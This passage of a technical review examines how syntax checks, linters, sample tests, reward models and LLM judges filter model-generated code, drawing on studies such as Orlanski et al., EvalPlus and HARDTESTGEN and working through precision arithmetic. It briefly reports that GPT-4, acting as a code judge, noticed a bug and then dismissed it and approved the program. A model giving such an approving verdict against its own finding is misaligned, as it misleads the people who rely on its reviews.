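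Multiplying false acceptance rates gives the wrong joint rate for parsing followed by sample tests. A program that doesn't parse can't run, so the tests already reject everything the parser rejects. The joint rate is therefore 50%, the same as for the tests alone, rather than the 48.5% that multiplication gives (0.97 × 0.50). Adding a parsing check to the tests saves time but doesn't improve precision. It may even reject a working program if the parser is for a different version of the language from the one that runs the tests.

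The same reasoning applies to name checks if the tests call the function by name. A truncation check could still catch incomplete programs that pass the examples. If the output limit cut off a branch for negative numbers, the remaining code might pass examples without negative numbers, and only the stop reason would show that the program is incomplete.

The order of the checks affects how much computation they take, but not the joint verdict. Böttcher and colleagues calculate how much testing it saves to run a second test only on cases that passed the first. In the table's example, parsing removes about 2 candidates in 100, and those would have crashed at once anyway. Sample tests remove 40 in 100, so running them before a large suite saves far more computation.

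An extra check can also lower precision. Fanshawe and colleagues report that requiring both tests to be positive usually raises precision but isn't guaranteed to. Suppose 20 correct and 40 wrong programs pass the sample tests, and a rule against hesitant comments then removes 2 of each. It removes 10% of the correct programs but only 5% of the wrong ones, so precision falls from 33.3% to 32.1%. The effect of a check depends on how it performs on the programs that reach it, so a rule that looks useful on all candidates may be useless on those that have already passed the tests.

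The same arithmetic applies to a filter before ranking. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) describes a system in which a small language model writes code to recompute a solution's arithmetic, the system discards solutions that fail, and a reward model ranks the rest. For a simplified generator that is right half the time, Kang and colleagues prove that rejecting more wrong answers, with recall held fixed, makes best-of-N more successful for any N of at least two. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the filter helped overall, but results got worse in geometry and at the hardest level. Kang and colleagues note that the filter can't recover a correct solution it has rejected, which may account for some of those losses.

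### Running the same check again

Running a parser twice on the same text gives the same verdict, as does running the same tests twice on a deterministic program. Repeating a check can matter only if its verdict varies between runs. Verdicts from language-model judges do vary, and so may the context fields in AutoPyVerifier, which a language model fills in.

Iyengar models such a judge by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance per call. The system calls the judge k times and takes the majority verdict. As k grows, this converges to the verdict the judge returns in more than half of calls. When k is large, a wrong answer that the judge accepts in 30% of calls will almost never be accepted by the majority, while one that it accepts in 75% of calls almost always will.

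More calls therefore lower the limit on precision exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In one of Iyengar's worked examples, 60% of wrong answers pass the judge in 75% of calls, and the rest pass in 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If recall stays at 90% and p is 0.4, the limit drops from 56.1% to 50.0%. Voting can still raise the limit when it increases the false acceptance rate. With the same wrong answers, if the judge accepts each correct answer in 60% of calls, voting raises recall from 60% to nearly 100% and the limit from 46.0% to 52.6%.

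Iyengar then tested this on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, treating a call to a randomly chosen judge as one check. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a vote of nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but measured success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly repeated the error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success improved by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

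For rule-based checks, the useful equivalent of a second opinion is a test with new inputs. Because this is a different check, the arithmetic for combined checks applies to it.

### Picking the highest score

Some verifiers score each candidate, and the system submits the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range. The success rate then approaches the precision among candidates with the very highest scores, even if such candidates are rare. The following invented example has 100 candidates and three possible scores.

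| Score | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 72 | 5% |

The score is informative, since most correct programs score 2 or 3 and most wrong ones score 1. But a few wrong programs score higher than almost all correct ones. Picking the highest-scoring candidate succeeds 20% of the time with one candidate and about 54% with ten. With a hundred candidates, at least one nearly always scores 3, and success falls to about 26%. Choosing at random among candidates that score at least 2 would instead have a success rate that approaches 66.7% as the number of candidates grows.

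Dorner and colleagues express this with the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false acceptance rate as the threshold changes. If the curve starts at zero, the limit for best-of-N as N grows is the precision formula with t/f replaced by the slope of the curve at its strictest end. If the curve is concave, adding candidates never makes the result worse. The curve in the example is not concave, because tightening the threshold from 2 to 3 makes the accepted set worse.

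They also prove that results at small N can't determine the limit as N grows. For any finite set of trials, some other scoring function would give almost the same results at first, but its results would then rise to 100%, and another's would fall to zero. In one of their experiments, several verifiers gave nearly identical results on a school mathematics question with up to three candidates, then diverged.

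On MATH-500, Iyengar found that picking the output with the highest score from Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers, succeeded on 86 to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. But on GPQA the same method reached about 43%, less than a single judge call.

An accept-or-reject check has only two scores, so its top score is "accepted" and the limit is tp/s again. If a system ranks programs by the number of tests they pass, the limit is the precision among programs that pass every test. Counting passed tests helps choose a fallback when no program passes them all, but it can't distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that also passes every test.

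### Where real tasks depart from the formula

Everything so far concerns one task with fixed rates. Putting averages over many tasks into the formula can give badly wrong answers. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in Iyengar's mathematics data 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

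A flawed check makes the difference larger. Suppose p is 0.4 on half the tasks and zero on the other half, which averages 0.2. The strong suite from the first table then has a limit of 97.1% on the solvable tasks and zero on the others. Its overall limit is 48.5%, compared with 92.6% if p were 0.2 on every task.

Variation in the false acceptance rate can have the opposite effect. Suppose p is 0.2 everywhere, but the sample tests reject every wrong program on half the tasks and accept every program on the other half. The average false acceptance rate is still 50%, as in the table, but the limit is 60% instead of 33.3%. Real sample tests are also uneven. They accepted no wrong programs on most of the CodeContests problems Iyengar examined, but accepted many on a few.

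When tasks differ in difficulty, a late acceptance is less trustworthy than an early one, because the tasks that still have no accepted output after many rejections are mostly the hard ones. On a single task, an acceptance is equally trustworthy on any draw. With the half-solvable tasks above and the strong suite, about 7% of acceptances on the first draw are wrong, compared with about 89% of those that come only after ten rejections.

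In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took before the verifier had both accepted and rejected some answers, then had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three to four attempts and 49% for five to eight. A stopping rule that allows many attempts will therefore accept a growing share of wrong answers in the later attempts, even though the check hasn't changed.

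The check's error rates also vary with problem difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Recall rose steadily as problems got easier, but the rate at which the models rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend. In Iyengar's GPQA data, both recall and the false acceptance rate varied with difficulty. These results are for model-based verifiers, and the recall of a test suite with correct expected outputs probably depends much less on difficulty. The test suite's false acceptance rate still depends on whether its inputs include the cases that a wrong program mishandles.

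Forecasts can be distorted if they use average judge error rates instead of the rates for individual tasks. When Iyengar used average rates for GPQA, the formula predicted that nine judge calls would add 10.0 points with 64 candidates, but the actual gain was 4.8. With the rates measured on individual tasks in a labelled pilot sample, the predicted gain was 4.6.

When candidates come from different models, their failures are also dependent, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 points from using both, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

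Finally, f depends on both the check and the generator. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers caught weak generators' errors more easily than strong generators' errors. In Iyengar's data, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models when the threshold was fixed. The difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to reset, so if it accepts a stronger generator's mistakes, the remedy is to write more tests.

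## Experiments that compare cheap filters on the same candidates

The formulas show how much depends on a check's false acceptance rate, but that rate has to be measured by experiment. The cleanest design keeps the candidates fixed and changes only the filter. Orlanski and colleagues compared a syntax check, a linter, one test, ten tests and a full test suite this way. Running even one test helped a great deal on contest problems, while the syntax check and linter, which only read the code, barely changed the result.

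### One pool of candidates, four filters

Orlanski and colleagues sampled 128 programs per problem from each of five Qwen 2.5 Coder models, with 500 million to 14 billion parameters. They compared several filters on these programs. A syntax filter removes programs that don't parse. A lint filter removes programs in which Pylint, a tool that reads Python code and reports likely mistakes, finds an error. Two test filters run either the first test or the first ten tests of the problem's suite, and remove any program that fails a test or takes more than three seconds.

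A ranking method then picks one of the remaining programs. The simpler method is a vote, which runs every program through a formatter and submits the one whose text then occurs most often. The other is a reward model, trained on pairs of correct and wrong programs to score the correct one higher. The results are best-of-64 scores, which give the chance that the top-ranked program among 64 random candidates is correct.

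These are the figures for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) generator on CodeContests, with a 1.5B reward model:

| Filter | Share of text removed | Best-of-64, vote | Best-of-64, reward model | Programs per second, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.55% | 6.34% | 22.5 |
| Syntax | 0.8% | 2.55% | 6.58% | 25.1 |
| Lint | 5.4% | 2.67% | 6.60% | 22.6 |
| One test | 88.9% | 15.72% | 16.86% | 58.4 |
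| Ten tests | 93.4% | 17.12% | 18.06% | 65.8 |

Selecting with the full suite succeeds 20.69% of the time. This is the highest possible rate, because the full suite also determines which programs are labeled correct, and the remaining draws contain no correct program. With voting, one test achieves 73% of the full suite's gain over no filter, and ten tests achieve 80%. The linter's gain of 0.12 percentage points equals about a fifth of one problem in the 165-problem test set.

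Voting came close to picking at random here because the 7B model wrote about 127 different programs in 128 attempts, so there were almost no duplicates to count. The voting column is therefore a good measure of what each filter achieves by itself. The reward model more than doubles the result without a test filter, but adds less than a point after ten tests.

The design favours the test filters in two ways. First, their tests come from the same suite as the reference labels, so a program labelled correct can fail them only by exceeding the shorter time limit. Recall is therefore close to 100%, and the experiment measures only how many wrong programs the filters accept. Second, CodeContests problems have fewer than two sample tests on average, so a system with only those tests would probably get results closer to the one-test row than the ten-test row.

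The syntax and lint filters tested by Orlanski and colleagues removed few candidates. Averaged over benchmarks and generators, the syntax filter removed 1.30% and the linter 2.62%, while ten tests removed 90 to 97% on CodeContests. These averages come from a table that counts tokens rather than programs, so long programs weigh more than short ones. A separate count of the 7B model's programs across benchmarks gives 4.0% for syntax, 3.7% for lint and 49.6% for ten tests.

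The 14B generator is an exception. Syntax filtering raised its voting result from 2.21% to 5.23%, a gain of about five problems. The paper doesn't explain this, but with so few duplicates, the vote may depend on how the program breaks ties, in which case a small change in the pool can affect the result. With the 1.5B reward model, syntax filtering made little difference for this generator, but linting lowered the result from 12.86% to 8.90%. The linter probably rejected some working programs, which is a risk with any rule that treats suspicious-looking code as wrong.

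### Easier tasks leave less to remove

The same comparison on HumanEval and MBPP, again with the 7B generator and voting, shows smaller gains:

| Filter | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.21% | 66.36% |
| Syntax | 84.22% | 66.63% |
| Lint | 84.23% | 67.44% |
| One test | 87.62% | 76.07% |
| Ten tests | 92.46% | 86.06% |
| Full suite | 95.97% | 90.04% |

Most candidates were already correct. On a typical HumanEval task, the model wrote about 101 different programs, and 78 of them passed every test. This leaves few wrong programs for a filter to remove, and a vote or even a random pick usually selects a correct program without filtering.

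One test also helps less on these benchmarks, covering 29% of the distance to the ceiling on HumanEval and 41% on MBPP, compared with 73% on CodeContests. Part of the reason may be that a single contest test can contain many cases. The example input for the repeated-string problem described earlier contains ten strings, and a program has to get all ten right, whereas a HumanEval test is usually one call with one expected result. The wrong programs probably differ as well, since when a model nearly always solves a task, its few wrong programs tend to fail on unusual inputs.

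The syntax filter had even fewer errors to catch here than on CodeContests. Before filtering, Orlanski and colleagues ran the HumanEval and MBPP outputs through a clean-up tool that uses a parser to extract the relevant code. This can remove a broken ending before the syntax filter runs. The near-zero effect in these two columns therefore doesn't show that the raw outputs were free of syntax errors.

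### Bugs that survive reading

Orlanski and colleagues examined programs that the reward model ranked in its top 16 but that failed the first test, to see what errors the tests caught. Some differed from working code by a single character. In Python, `/` produces a fraction and `//` rounds down, so `(5 + 6) / 2` is 5.5, which can't be used as a position in a list. The difference also matters for negative numbers, since `int(-3 / 2)` is -1 but `-3 // 2` is -2.

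Another group of programs removed items from a collection inside a loop. A simple version of the mistake, meant to delete all negative numbers, looks like this:

```python
for x in items:
    if x < 0:
        items.remove(x)
```

A loop that removes negative numbers from a list while iterating over it turns [-1, -2, 3] into [-2, 3]. Removing -1 moves the other items up one place, so the loop skips -2. The code parses and looks finished. A test catches the bug only if its input contains two negative numbers in a row, and the code gives the right answer for [-1, 4, -2].

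Some patterns on the paper's list are not bugs. The two most over-represented in the overrated programs are loops that begin with `while len(x)`, which are 46 times as common as in correct programs, and arithmetic on large integers, which is 40 times as common. For a list, `while len(x) > 0` does the same thing as `while x`. Python's integers don't overflow, so the "wrong" and "corrected" versions of the arithmetic example give identical results. These patterns may be common in programs that fail for some other reason.

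Syntax filtering changes so little partly because the reward model already ranks programs that fail to parse too low for them to be likely choices. Their average rank was 97 out of 128, even though the reward model's training data contained no syntax errors. Programs that failed tests had an average rank of 65, and Orlanski and colleagues take the gap of 31 places as evidence that the reward model overrates these programs.

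That average is weak evidence on CodeContests, because any filter that removes more than 90% of 128 candidates will remove programs whose average rank is close to the middle. The rank of the best-ranked program each filter removes is more informative. Across benchmarks, with the 7B generator and the larger reward model, that rank was about 35 for the ten-test filter and 107 for the syntax filter, so the tests remove programs that had a real chance of being submitted.

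In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected wrong programs that pass weak checks. On one of their benchmarks, the checks required only that the program parse and be under 500 characters long. Most of the programs had one of three faults, which may not show in the syntax: a mistake in the algorithm, a missed detail of the task, or a failure to handle an unusual input.

One program that Gu and colleagues print is supposed to decide whether every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. It only compares the number of "<" and ">" characters, so it accepts "><<>", where the first bracket closes nothing. GPT-3.5 judged the program correct. The task description gives "><<>" as an example that should return False, so running the supplied examples would have exposed the error. Running them would also have exposed the errors in two more of the printed programs. For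 one of those two, GPT-4 identified the mistake but dismissed it and approved the program.

On balanced sets of correct and incorrect programs, GPT-3.5 and two open models judged correctness accurately about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 reached about 80%. Current models are much better at reading code, but the examples still show how much running a program once can add to reading it.

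### Most survivors can still be wrong

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how many wrong candidates remain after filtering with tests chosen at random from the suite. After one test, their "false positive rate" was 86.3% for the 1.5B generator and 79.6% for the 3B generator. After ten tests, it was 60.1% and 51.2%. As explained earlier, these figures only make sense as the share of accepted candidates that are wrong.

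The choice of tests made little difference on average. Across random subsets of tests, the share of wrong programs among those that passed had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 percentage points. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that wrong programs tend to fail broadly, so one test is about as good as another. This conclusion fits the many programs that fail the first test better than the wrong ones that pass it, since nine more tests caught enough of these to lower the share by more than 25 points.

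The 3B generator's results show how a filter can produce the gains in the first table even when 80% of the programs that survive it are wrong. After one test, voting picked a correct program in 9.65% of draws, while the pool contained a correct program in 14.92%. So when there was a correct program to find, the system found it about 65% of the time. Most of the wrong survivors probably belonged to problems that the model never solved. Submitting a wrong program to such a problem does little harm in a contest. For a gate that ships code to users, the 80% matters more than the 65%, because the gate would let those wrong programs through.

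Iyengar evaluated the public sample tests as a filter, using 80,403 different CodeContests programs written by two Llama 3 models and Gemma-7B. Each program ran on the public tests as the check and on all tests to get the reference label. False acceptances were rare except on the few problems mentioned earlier. Even so, most accepted programs can still be wrong when few candidates are correct. If only 1 candidate in 100 is correct, a false acceptance rate of 4% makes about 80% of the accepted programs wrong.

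With so few false acceptances, further sampling kept raising the success rate. In Iyengar's simulations on problems held out from planning, the rate rose from 2.9% with a budget of 4 units per problem to 15.3% with 256 units. One unit is roughly what it takes to generate one sample from an 8B model. Running all 80,403 programs took about an hour and a half on an eight-core laptop.

### What the filters cost

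Orlanski and colleagues write that the overhead of syntax and lint filtering slows the pipeline by a factor of 10.42 with the smaller reward model and 4.24 with the larger one. This conflicts with their main results table, where both reward models processed more programs per second with the syntax filter on all four benchmarks (the fourth, GSM8K, has grade-school mathematics problems solved in code). Linting slowed them in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than a factor of 1.8. A tenfold slowdown appears only with voting on CodeContests, where throughput fell from about 64,800 programs per second to 6,100 because voting is so fast that even parsing takes up most of the running time.

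Test filters save time because they leave the reward model far fewer programs to score. When ten tests filtered the candidates first, the 1.5B reward model processed almost three times as many candidates per second as without a filter. The full test suite processed about three candidates per second.

At cloud prices from January 2026, selecting from 100,000 CodeContests programs cost about $28 with the full suite, $1.30 to $2.40 with tests followed by a reward model, and $0.69 with ten tests followed by a vote. With voting, going from one test to ten added six cents to the cost and 1.4 points to accuracy. The reward model added another 0.9 points for roughly two to three times the total price. Someone on a small budget should run more tests before adding a reward model.

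Orlanski and colleagues leave one further saving for future work: running a few tests on everything and the full suite only on the survivors.

### The same result at AlphaCode's scale

In 2022, sample tests removed about 99% of AlphaCode's programs. A syntax check would have removed far fewer. Li and colleagues report that 89.5% of the 9B model's Python programs had valid syntax and 61.6% of its C++ programs compiled.

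Without the test filter, the share of problems solved stayed flat as the number of samples grew, because ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten from a thousand. With the filter, more samples raised the share. Grouping the remaining programs by behaviour raised it further, from 24.2% to 28.4% for a 1B model with a million samples.

Li and colleagues also reproduce results for Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, on the introductory problems of a benchmark called APPS. Codex solved 4.1% of them with one unfiltered program per problem. Generating 1,000 programs per problem and picking one that passed the examples raised this to 22.8%. At least one of the 1,000 was correct for 25.0% of the problems, so filtering on the examples came within 2.2 percentage points of perfect selection. All three figures are somewhat too high because the APPS test suite accepts a fair number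 of wrong programs.

Filtering by the example tests worked less well on AlphaCode's harder problems. The largest model produced at least one program that passed the examples on 92% of validation problems, but it solved only about a third of the problems with ten submissions each. On many problems, either every program that passed was wrong or the correct ones were among thousands of others and were not submitted.

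### Lint scores as a tie-breaker

A linter can also score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. In *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) generated 200 candidates per HumanEval task with GPT-3.5-Turbo and ran them on inputs the model also wrote. They ignored the model's expected outputs, which are often wrong, and measured how often two candidates gave the same output.

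Each candidate's total is the sum of its agreement with every candidate, weighted by the other candidate's static score. The static score combines the Pylint rating with a measure of how many branches the code has. A program does well if it behaves like many others with high static scores.

The full method picked a correct program for 134 of the 164 tasks. With all static tidiness scores set to 1, so that only agreement counted, it picked a correct program for 131, three fewer.

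Liu and colleagues also report 112 correct picks with the execution part switched off. They switched it off by setting every agreement value to 1, which gives each candidate the same total, the sum of all the static scores. Every candidate ties, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice among them. The experiment shows that agreement between outputs is valuable, but not how well lint scores would rank programs without it.

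### How often each kind of error occurs

A syntax check can help only if the generator makes syntax errors, and newer models make few. In Python exercises, *CodeEval* (2026) found syntax errors in 1.8% of cases on average and runtime or logic errors in 12.4%. The 12.4% is described in the paper as a share of all failures, but these error types would then leave most failures unexplained, so both figures are probably shares of all answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an outlier with 7.3% syntax errors.

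The trend is similar in a less familiar language. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), models wrote the conditions that a program verifier needs to prove code correct. Parse and type errors affected 27% of GPT-4's attempts but only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's, even counting unsuccessful repair attempts.

The programming language also affects what a check can catch before the code runs. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 52,669 programs that didn't compile and 34,057 that crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. The most common compile errors were missing imports and mismatched types, followed by undeclared variables. A Python program with the same mistakes would usually parse and then fail at run time. A compile check in Rust or C++ is much stronger than a parse check in Python,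 so the near-zero effect of syntax filtering in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment doesn't carry over to those languages.

In C++, Qwen2.5 14B produced 2,486 programs that didn't compile, GPT-4.1-mini produced 347 and GPT-oss-120b produced 102. Each model wrote five solutions to each of 1,651 problems, so if these counts cover first attempts only, the failure rates are about 30%, 4% and 1%. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, so their data can't be used to compare compile errors with logic errors. A language model assigned the categories, and its labels exactly matched human labels in 81 to 91% of a sample.

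Truncation is harder to count because researchers usually record it as a syntax error, but Orlanski and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. They capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. The 14B model's unparseable CodeContests programs average 1,611 tokens, so that figure must include the problem statement. Statements average 621 tokens, which leaves about 990 for the program, so most of these programs probably reached the cap. A higher limit would have prevented many of the errors that the syntax filter caught.

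### Function calls

When a model outputs a tool call instead of a program, a structural check compares the call's function name and arguments with those of an expected call, without running anything. Unlike parsing, this can easily reject correct outputs. If a weather function uses Celsius by default, a call that leaves out the unit does the same thing as one that states it, but an exact match accepts only one of them. A looser check that compares only names and types accepts both, but it also accepts a call with the wrong city.

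Running the call and comparing results avoids both errors in this case, but the weather may change between two runs, and a call that sends an email or makes a payment isn't safe to repeat. A structural check may then be the only practical option, which makes it especially important to measure how often it rejects correct calls. The code experiments above don't provide an estimate of that rate, because parsing seldom rejects a working program.

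### How far the results carry

Orlanski and colleagues tested single-file Python programs written by models from 2024, and their reward models came from the same Qwen family as the generators. A syntax filter removes even fewer programs when the generator is stronger. Sample tests may also be less effective with stronger generators, since the rise in false acceptances that Iyengar found for such generators on HumanEval also appears on CodeContests. The size of the gain from one test, about 13 points for the 7B model, is therefore specific to this setting.

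In a large repository, installing dependencies and starting an isolated environment can take longer than the test itself, so running one test may take nearly as long as running ten, and a quick compile or import check may save more time than it did here. All of these comparisons also use the full test suite to decide which programs are correct, although a program that passes it can still be wrong.

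## Studies that re-test accepted programs with larger test suites

The comparisons of filters counted a program as correct if it passed the full test suite. Re-testing studies check that assumption by running a much larger suite on the programs that a small suite accepted and counting the failures. If 100 programs passed the small suite and 12 of them fail the larger one, at least 12% of the accepted programs are wrong, provided the new tests are valid. The true share may be higher, because the larger suite can miss bugs too.

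Re-testing only accepted programs can't measure recall, because it leaves out the programs the small suite rejected. Finding correct programs among those requires an independent verdict, for example from a contest's official judge. Studies of contest problems have used such verdicts and found that some suites reject nearly every correct program.

### EvalPlus and the bugs that the original tests miss

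The best-known larger suites are HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which Jiawei Liu and three colleagues released in 2023 under the name EvalPlus. They made new inputs by altering and recombining existing ones while keeping each value's type, and ran a trusted solution to get the expected outputs.

Stroebl and colleagues print a number of programs that pass the original tests and fail the extended ones. One HumanEval task asks for a function that sorts number words, so that "three one two" becomes "one two three". Code Llama 7B wrote a program that works like this:

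```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    order = "zero one two three four five six seven eight nine".split()
    present = numbers.split()
    return " ".join(w for w in order if w in present)
```

One program goes through ten number words in order and keeps each one that occurs in the input. It can list a word only once, so for "three one three" it returns "one three". Another program should count the pairs in a list that have a certain property, but it stores them in a set, so for [2, 2, 2] it counts one pair instead of three. Both programs would pass any surface check.

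Some of the printed failures are less clear-cut. One MBPP task asks for all words of at least four characters, and GPT-3.5's program splits the text at spaces and keeps every piece of that length or more. In an extended test, a sentence ends in "long.", and the program returns "long." where the expected answer is "long". The task doesn't mention punctuation, so the program counts as wrong only because the trusted solution drops the full stop. Stroebl and colleagues note that tasks in both benchmarks often don't specify how to handle such cases.

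The larger suites also had faults. EvalPlus's developers withdrew 21 broken tasks from MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 more because, for each task, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause was comparison code that crashed on very large numbers. If they had kept these tasks, they would have counted correct programs as wrong.

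The study also excluded 43 tasks, 14 from HumanEval+ and 29 from MBPP+, on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Excluding them hardly changed the results, but these are the tasks where the original suite may have rejected correct programs. The study therefore treats the original tests as having perfect recall and measures only wrong acceptances.

### Repeated sampling from a weak model

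With the remaining tasks, Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model can match a strong one by trying until it passes the original tests. From each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task, and ran the extended suites on those that passed the original tests. For Cohere's small model Command Light, they used 1,000 programs per HumanEval task because it so rarely passed.

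Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. This limits resampling, because a weak model can't match a strong one with any number of attempts if its accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's single samples. Several models could not match a single GPT-4o sample for this reason.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they sort tasks into easy ones (58%), where the model writes a correct program 87% of the time, and hard ones (42%), where it succeeds 13% of the time. They set the false acceptance rate at 25% for both. A single unchecked program is then correct on 56% of tasks. With unlimited attempts, the model gets 96% of easy tasks right but only 37% of hard ones, or 72% overall. Any model that gets more than 72% right on its first try would still do better.

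Two features of the data affect how far this result generalizes. First, much of the effect comes from tasks with inadequate tests. The original suite's precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, and better tests for those tasks would raise the limit. Second, weak models produced no passing program for some tasks, so the share of accepted programs that would be correct on those tasks is unknown. Stroebl and colleagues computed bounds by assuming either that all would be correct or that none would. The uncertainty is largest for Command Light, which still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts.

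### When another attempt is worth the risk

The harm from a wrong program that passes may outweigh the benefit of a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues therefore added 1 point for each correct submission, subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each wrong one, and gave a score of 0 when no program passed. They shuffled the stored programs 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit on attempts up to 200.

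With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the attempts themselves were not penalized. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. GPT-4o's curves were nearly flat because it solves most tasks on the first attempt.

The limits are low because late acceptances are less likely to be correct than early ones. The two-group figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how quickly acceptances become less reliable. The table tracks the tasks that still have no accepted program. The last column gives the highest penalty for a wrong acceptance at which the next attempt is still worthwhile, which is the chance of a correct acceptance divided by the chance of a wrong one.

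| Attempt | Easy tasks among those left | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 0.62 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is enough, and if it does more than 5.1 times as much, the model shouldn't be used with this check. If it does less than about 0.6 times as much, further attempts are always worthwhile.

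The real curves vary more than this. For Llama 3.1 70B, the chance that an accepted program is wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile with those models when a wrong program would do little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference. Setting a limit on attempts requires measuring the curve for the model in use and estimating the harm a wrong program would do, which depends on whether anybody reviews the code before it runs.

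### What happens when the generator improves

Iyengar's false acceptance rates for HumanEval are based on the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. They rise from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. More capable models generally had higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across all 17 models (1 means identical order). On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong can fall at the same time, as the first section explained, but it doesn't have to. The following counts are invented, for 1,000 programs from each generator and a test suite that accepts every correct program.

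| Generator | Correct | Wrong | Wrong but accepted | False acceptance rate | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 900 | 18 | 2% | 15% |
| Modest upgrade | 300 | 700 | 84 | 12% | 22% |
| Large upgrade | 900 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 3% |

With the modest upgrade, the false acceptance rate grows sixfold while the ratio of correct to wrong programs grows only about fourfold, so wrong programs make up a larger share of the accepted set. With the large upgrade, the false acceptance rate grows fifteenfold but the ratio grows 81-fold, so that share becomes much smaller. But the check still accepts 30 wrong programs instead of 18. A team that judges a check by the number of bugs that reach users could see that number rise after switching to a better model.

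In the measurements so far, the share of accepted programs that are wrong seems to fall as models get stronger. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that, on the same contest problems and with the same tests, 48% of accepted programs were wrong for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 38% for the 14B version and 15% for GPT-4o. This comparison covers only three models, two of them from one family, so a team can't count on the same trend when it upgrades its own model.

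It is less certain why a strong model's wrong programs pass more often. They may be closer to correct, missing one case rather than using a broken algorithm. The mix of tasks probably matters too. A false acceptance rate can't be calculated for a task on which a model makes no mistakes, so a strong model's average comes from the few tasks it still fails, and those may have weak tests or ambiguous wording. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them sometimes fail would help separate the two explanations.

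In either case, the check's error rate on last year's model is a poor estimate of its error rate on this year's. Iyengar recommends measuring the error rate again whenever the generator changes.

### Contest suites scored against official verdicts

Programming contests allow a fuller test because their judging sites give a verdict on any submitted program, including those that a homemade suite rejects. *HARDTESTGEN* scores three suites against such verdicts on 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, using ten programs per problem from each of three models. The suites are the CodeContests tests, made mostly by altering existing inputs; the tests in the TACO training dataset, whose inputs a language model wrote directly; and the project's own suite, HARDTESTS. The paper also compares the suites on human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

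| Programs written by | CodeContests | TACO | HARDTESTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.6% / 86.0% | 61.0% / 79.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.8% / 89.6% | 70.2% / 78.9% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% / 89.0% | 87.8% / 75.4% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 77.9% / 86.3% | 81.5% / 80.8% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

On human-written programs, HARDTESTS is only about one point more precise than CodeContests, and TACO is more precise than both. On the 7B model's programs, HARDTESTS is almost 28 points more precise than CodeContests. A suite validated on human mistakes may therefore perform quite differently on a model's mistakes. One reason is that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human-written ones, and the older suites have few inputs large enough to catch a slow program.

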